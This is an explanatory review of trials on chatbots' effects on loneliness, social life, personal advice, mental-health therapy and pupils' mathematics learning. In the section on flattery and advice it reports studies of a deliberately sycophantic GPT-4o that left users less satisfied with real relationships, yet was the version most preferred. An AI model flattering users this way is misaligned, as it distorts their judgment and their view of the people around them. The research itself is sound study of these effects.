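In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants, randomly assigning them to stop for either 14 days or one day. A browser extension blocked common AI sites and checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from any device. About 84% of participants said they used ChatGPT most often for productivity, and only 3% of the conversations they shared concerned relationships or personal reflection.

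The table shows how much more the 14-day group changed than the one-day group.

| Outcome | Difference in standard deviations | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | −0.10 | Yes |
| Social support | +0.10 | Yes |
| In-person interactions | +0.18 | Yes |
| Satisfaction with social interactions | +0.14 | No |
| Time spent working | −0.05 | No |

An effect of 0.10 standard deviations is small. If loneliness scores follow a bell curve, it would move someone from the 50th percentile of loneliness to about the 46th. But the difference had not faded two weeks after the trial, when it was 0.16 standard deviations. By then the 14-day group also felt more competent and more in control of their own choices. Mood and general well-being did not differ significantly at either point.

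Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI replaces small exchanges with other people, even when it isn't used for company. Some participants asked relatives for recipes or discussed ideas with colleagues instead of asking a chatbot, but only 7.7% of written responses explicitly mentioned turning to people this way. About 42% described better social interactions, another 42% little or no change, and 9% worse or mixed ones.

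These results call for caution, partly because participants knew which group they were in. Someone who has given up AI for two weeks may expect to feel closer to people and answer accordingly. About 26% of the control group dropped out before the final survey, compared with 14% of the 14-day group. Reweighting the data to account for this gave similar results, but reweighting can correct only for differences the researchers measured. The trial also excluded anyone who would not stop using AI for $40 a week. Some users in the survey by Brynjolfsson and colleagues refused $500 a month, so the trial may have missed the people who benefit most from AI.

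The result for mood is also an average, so it would be zero if half the participants felt 0.2 standard deviations better without AI and the other half felt 0.2 worse. Loneliness did fall more among people who had had a ChatGPT account for longer, but not among those who spent more time using it each day.

Zhao and colleagues' trial recorded how long people worked and what kind of work they did, but not whether they liked it, so it provides little evidence about job satisfaction. A chatbot that writes someone's reports could make the job more enjoyable by removing tedious work, even if the hours stay the same, or less enjoyable by leaving them only the checking.

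### Heavy use and loneliness

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), from MIT and OpenAI, ran a better-known trial, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*. They asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned participants to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they liked. The trial had no group that abstained from using the chatbot.

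On average, participants were slightly less lonely at the end of the trial but socialised slightly less with other people. The trial had no comparison group without a chatbot, so either change could be due to the time of year. People who used the chatbot more each day ended up lonelier, socialised less and were more emotionally dependent on it. The regression coefficients were 0.03 for loneliness (on a scale from 1 to 4), −0.05 for socialising (0 to 5) and 0.10 for emotional dependence (1 to 5).

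One explanation is that lonely people talk to chatbots more. Fang and colleagues partly dealt with this by adjusting for how lonely each person was at the start, but that doesn't account for what happened later. Someone who went through a divorce in the second week might talk to the chatbot more and end the month lonelier, even if the chatbot did him no harm. Use was also light, averaging 5.3 minutes a day with a maximum of about 28, so we can learn little from the trial about people who talk to a companion for hours.

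The comparison between voice and text looks stronger because the researchers randomly assigned participants to each. After adjusting for time spent, users of either voice were less lonely and less dependent than text users. But the assignment itself affected time spent, which averaged 4.4 minutes a day for text and 6.2 for the expressive voice. Five minutes a day was therefore fairly heavy use for text but light use for the expressive voice, so the adjustment may compare different kinds of people.

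Following people over time gives somewhat stronger evidence than surveying them once. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed companion-chatbot users twice and found that those who engaged more with their chatbots tended to have lower well-being, apparently because they had less contact with people in person. The pattern remained when the researchers left out 108 people who had stopped using their chatbots. But an event such as moving to a new city could both reduce someone's social life and lead them to chat more, so this evidence is still weaker than a trial's.

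### Flattery and advice

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports the three-week experiment on sycophantic chatbots that Ruan and colleagues describe. Most of the 1,364 American adults who took part had 12 conversations about personal matters with a version of GPT-4o that was sycophantic, neutral or inclined to challenge them. Those who used the sycophantic version rated their satisfaction with real-world social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 among those who used the neutral version, a difference of 0.20 standard deviations.

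Participants did not spend less time with other people. Ibrahim and colleagues think the chatbot changed participants' standard of comparison. The neutral group felt better understood by people than by the chatbot by 0.56 points, compared with only 0.13 points in the sycophantic group. A friend who needs the story explained twice may seem disappointing compared with a chatbot that always understands at once.

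The effect might be smaller in ordinary use, because the researchers chose topics on which flattery could do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. Mood did not differ between the versions. The trial included a group without AI, but that group completed surveys only at the start and end, and the main results on social satisfaction compare the chatbots with one another. They show that flattery was worse than neutrality, but they don't show whether a neutral chatbot was better or worse than no chatbot.

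People may still choose the sycophantic version. In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three versions, and 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. Those people were more likely than the other participants to say that it understood them best, but not more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice.

People can also follow an AI's advice without a measurable effect on their well-being. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, studied 2,302 people in the UK. Most of them discussed their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o for 20 minutes, while a control group talked to it about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, about three-quarters of the first group said they had followed its advice, but their well-being was no higher than the control group's. Their well-being had been temporarily lower right after the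 conversation, perhaps because personal problems are less pleasant to think about than hobbies.

The control group also talked to a chatbot, so both kinds of conversation might have helped, or neither. A general well-being score can fail to reflect the value of good advice. Someone who has a suspicious mole checked because a chatbot suggested it may feel no happier two weeks later, even if the visit saves her life. Participants whose chatbot had personal information about them did report higher well-being than those whose chatbot had none, so how a system gives advice may matter.

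### Chatbots as therapists

The evidence of benefit is better for people with symptoms of mental illness. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau (2025) randomly assigned 210 adults with depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder either to use a chatbot called Therabot for four weeks or to join a waiting list. Symptoms improved significantly more with Therabot for all three conditions, at both four and eight weeks. Participants used it for an average of about six hours over the four weeks.

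A waiting list is a realistic comparison for people who can't get an appointment, but it doesn't show how Therabot compares with a human therapist or how much of the improvement came from regular attention of any kind. Staff also had to intervene 15 times over safety concerns such as suicidal thoughts, and corrected 13 inappropriate responses. The trial is therefore evidence for a supervised chatbot, and the results might be worse without supervision.

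A smaller trial suggests that a chatbot may not have to specialise in therapy to help. Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, compared a therapy app, ordinary ChatGPT and no intervention over three weeks in 147 people who were not receiving psychiatric treatment. The table gives each chatbot's effect compared with no intervention, in standard deviations.

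| Outcome | Therapy app | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Depression, main questionnaire | −0.47 | −0.44 |
| Depression, severity and impairment scale | −0.25 | −0.12 |
| Anxiety | −0.37 | −0.27 |
| Well-being | +0.12 | +0.20 |

Only the effects on the main depression questionnaire were statistically significant, and the two chatbots did not differ significantly on any measure. The trial had 43 to 60 people in each group, so it could easily have missed a moderate benefit or a real difference between the chatbots. Only 39% of the therapy group completed every session, compared with 62% of the ChatGPT group, so the app may have been less appealing.

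AI therapy chatbots appear to help more with depression than with anxiety. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots* pooled trials of chatbots that help people change unhelpful thoughts and habits. Across ten studies with 1,301 participants, depression fell by 0.40 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.17 to 0.62). Across eight studies of anxiety, the effect was close to zero.

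AI designed to support mental health may reduce loneliness. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), a randomised trial at several universities, students became less lonely over a semester whether or not they had the AI programme, but those who had it improved faster. They also felt slightly calmer, though no more energetic. This is compatible with the finding that ChatGPT users became less lonely when they stopped using it, because a programme built to support students can have a different effect from an assistant that answers questions people might otherwise have asked a friend.

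None of these trials is large enough to rule out rare but serious harm. If a chatbot contributed to a psychotic episode in one user in 10,000, there would be 10,000 cases among 100 million users, but a trial with 1,000 users would have only about a 10% chance of including at least one.

### Practice and exams

A tool can improve people's work while leaving them less able to do it alone. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues tested this in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2024), a study of nearly 1,000 high-school mathematics pupils in Turkey. According to Knowledge at Wharton, one group practised with GPT Base, which resembled ordinary ChatGPT. Another used GPT Tutor, which drew on teachers' input and gave hints instead of answers. A control group had no AI.

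During practice, pupils with GPT Base scored 48% higher than the control group, and those with GPT Tutor scored 127% higher. On a later exam without AI, the GPT Base group scored 17% lower than the control group, while the GPT Tutor group scored about the same. GPT Base harmed learning and GPT Tutor had no clear effect on it, so practice scores were a misleading measure of whether the tools helped pupils learn.

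According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, most pupils with GPT Base asked it for the answer. GPT Base was right only 51% of the time, and pupils copied its mistakes. A newer model would make far fewer mistakes, which would presumably raise practice scores further, but pupils who copy correct solutions without thinking may learn no more than those who copy wrong ones.

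The lost skill still matters because people who can't do the mathematics themselves will find it harder to notice when the AI is wrong, and pupils who copied wrong answers evidently did not notice. It may matter less than an exam without AI suggests, since these pupils will probably have AI for the rest of their lives, and few adults now suffer from being unable to do long division.

AI can also help people learn. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* compared 274 participants who received hints from ChatGPT, hints from human tutors or no help. Those with ChatGPT's hints had learning gains of 17%, while those without help had gains of 1.85%. Human tutors' hints produced smaller gains than ChatGPT's, but the difference was not statistically significant. Like the results for GPT Tutor, this suggests that the harm came from how pupils used GPT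 Base, not from AI help itself. None of these scores measures welfare directly, although learning mathematics may improve a pupil's life later, for instance by helping her qualify as a nurse.

### Whether better models do more good

None of these studies settles whether more capable models have better effects on people's lives. They might, because they make fewer mistakes and may detect sooner that someone is in danger. But if assistants increase loneliness by answering questions that people would otherwise ask one another, an assistant that can answer more questions might increase it further.

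A chatbot's instructions can change how it affects users even when the model stays the same. Ibrahim and colleagues used GPT-4o for every version of their chatbot, yet the versions had different effects on users' satisfaction with other people. Researchers comparing models therefore need to keep the instructions constant, or they may mistake the effect of a chatbot's manner for an effect of its capability.

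The closest comparison of models comes from education, and it concerns learning rather than well-being. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education* pooled many studies and found no significant difference in learning between ChatGPT-3.5 and ChatGPT-4, although the newer model reasons better. The suggested explanation is that the tasks rarely required more than the older model could do. The evidence is only moderate because the studies also differed in other ways.

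A newer model may give worse personal advice. In *When AI Gives Advice*, experts compared answers from language models with popular advice on Reddit. They generally preferred the models' answers, but rated GPT-4o above the newer GPT-5 on every measure except sycophancy. The study did not test whether following the advice helped anyone.

Therapy chatbots allow a looser comparison. *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots* reports that Woebot, which predates today's language models, reduced depression among students by about 0.44 standard deviations in two weeks. The two chatbots that Kuta and colleagues tested had almost the same effect as Woebot on the study's main questionnaire. If capability mattered a great deal, we might expect them to produce a larger improvement. But the similarity could be a coincidence,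 because the participants were different and Woebot's control group received written information while the control group in the Kuta study received nothing.

A direct test would randomly assign people to an older or a newer model, give both models the same instructions, hide which is which and follow everyone for at least several months. It would have to be large, because giving up AI altogether changed loneliness by only about 0.10 standard deviations in the trial by Zhao and colleagues, and the difference between two models is probably smaller. Detecting a difference of 0.05 would require about 6,300 people in each group, as in the homework chatbot example. That is a large sample for a university but a small one for a company with hundreds of millions of users, which could add a well-being survey when it tests a new model on some of them.
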